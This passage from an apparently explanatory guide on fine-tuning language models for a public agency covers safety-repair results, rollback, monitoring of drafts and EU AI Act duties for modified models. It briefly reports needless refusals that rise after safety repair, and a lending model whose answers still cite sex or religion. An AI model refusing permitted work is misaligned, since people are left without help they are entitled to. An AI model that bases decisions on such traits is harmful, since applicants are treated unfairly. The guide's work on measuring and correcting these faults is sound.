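| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
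| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Most of these repairs overshot the original model. This may not be an improvement, because needless refusals, which SafeTune counts separately, may also have risen. The results also come from single runs, and the table shows methods that worked. It omits seven other forms of protected retraining that barely beat ordinary fine-tuning.

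The effect on task performance varies widely between methods. One protected method left the model 8.9 points better at school mathematics than plain fine-tuning had. Another repair, SCRUB, cut the mathematics score to zero, which a developer who checked only refusals would have missed.

A repair may also improve a model's refusals in general without fixing a fault specific to its task. In the lending example, a patch followed by steering raised general refusals to 97.5% and improved the quality of the decisions. But 83.3% of the answers to the discrimination prompts still cited traits such as sex or religion, a higher share than before the model was trained on loans.

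### Roll back, retrain or repair

If a released model breaks one of the limits, the agency should restore the previous version before looking for the cause. It can do this only if it has kept that version's weights, instructions and index together. SafeTune can save a repaired model as a numbered version that a developer can roll back, and it blocks the release of any version that misses its safety thresholds.

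Retraining is the best remedy when the agency still has the data and some idea of the cause, such as missing refusals, too many epochs or a batch of bad letters. It takes little compute at this scale. Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter model on 1,800 examples in about 78 minutes on a laptop. Repair makes more sense for a developer who has lost the training data or can't afford another run. Either way, the agency has to repeat every test, because the weights have changed again.

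### What to watch after release

The employee who reads every draft is the agency's best source of information. The software should save each draft, the letter sent, the passages retrieved, and the versions of the model, instructions and index. Staff can then count wrong amounts, unsupported claims and needless refusals by language and subject. They should also record which decisions tenants appealed successfully, since those are errors the reader missed.

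The number of corrections varies partly by chance. If staff normally correct 150 of 1,000 drafts a month, the standard deviation is about 11, so a month with 160 corrections means little, while one with 180 is a clear warning. A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because the drafts may have improved or staff may have stopped paying attention. Adding a few drafts with known mistakes, and removing them before anything goes out, would show whether staff are still catching errors.

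The agency should rerun its fixed tests whenever anyone changes the weights, instructions or search software, or a provider updates the model. It should reserve some prompts for these tests so that nobody tunes the assistant to pass them.

### Who answers for a modified model

The weights the agency will use differ from those the starting model's developer tested. In the European Union, the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider.

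The European Commission's (2025) criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original counts as a model with systemic risk.

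The agency would come nowhere near this. Suppose it trains an 8-billion-parameter model for two epochs on 3,200 examples of 5,500 tokens each, or 35 million tokens in all. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (3.5 \times 10^7) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. Even the lower fallback limit is about 20,000 times higher. A modifier who did cross the line would normally have to document only the modification and its training data. If the original carried systemic risk, the modifier would take on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

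The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications add up. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosting company, the Commission decides case by case who modified it, and who controls the weights may be an important factor.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission states in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

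An agency below the threshold is still responsible for how it uses the model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists some systems that give access to essential public services as high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance under which a system that points an employee to relevant data can fall outside that category, because the task is preparatory, but one that makes a specific recommendation can't. The high-risk duties may therefore not apply to an assistant that finds the income rule, but may apply if it recommends a reduction of £42.50. Those duties start on 2 December 2027, though Mayer Brown finds it unclear whether public authorities benefit from the delay. From the same date, some users of high-risk systems must assess the effect on people's rights before using them. The Commission is taking comments on a draft form for this assessment until 15 January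 2027, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Licences add conditions wherever the agency is. The licences for Tiny Aya, the model that Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned, and for one of their training datasets forbid commercial use. Granite 4.1's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification, but anyone who passes on a modified copy must keep the original notices and mark the changed files. The licence also disclaims any warranty, so the agency can't count on IBM to share the cost if the fine-tuned model gives a tenant wrong information about an eviction.
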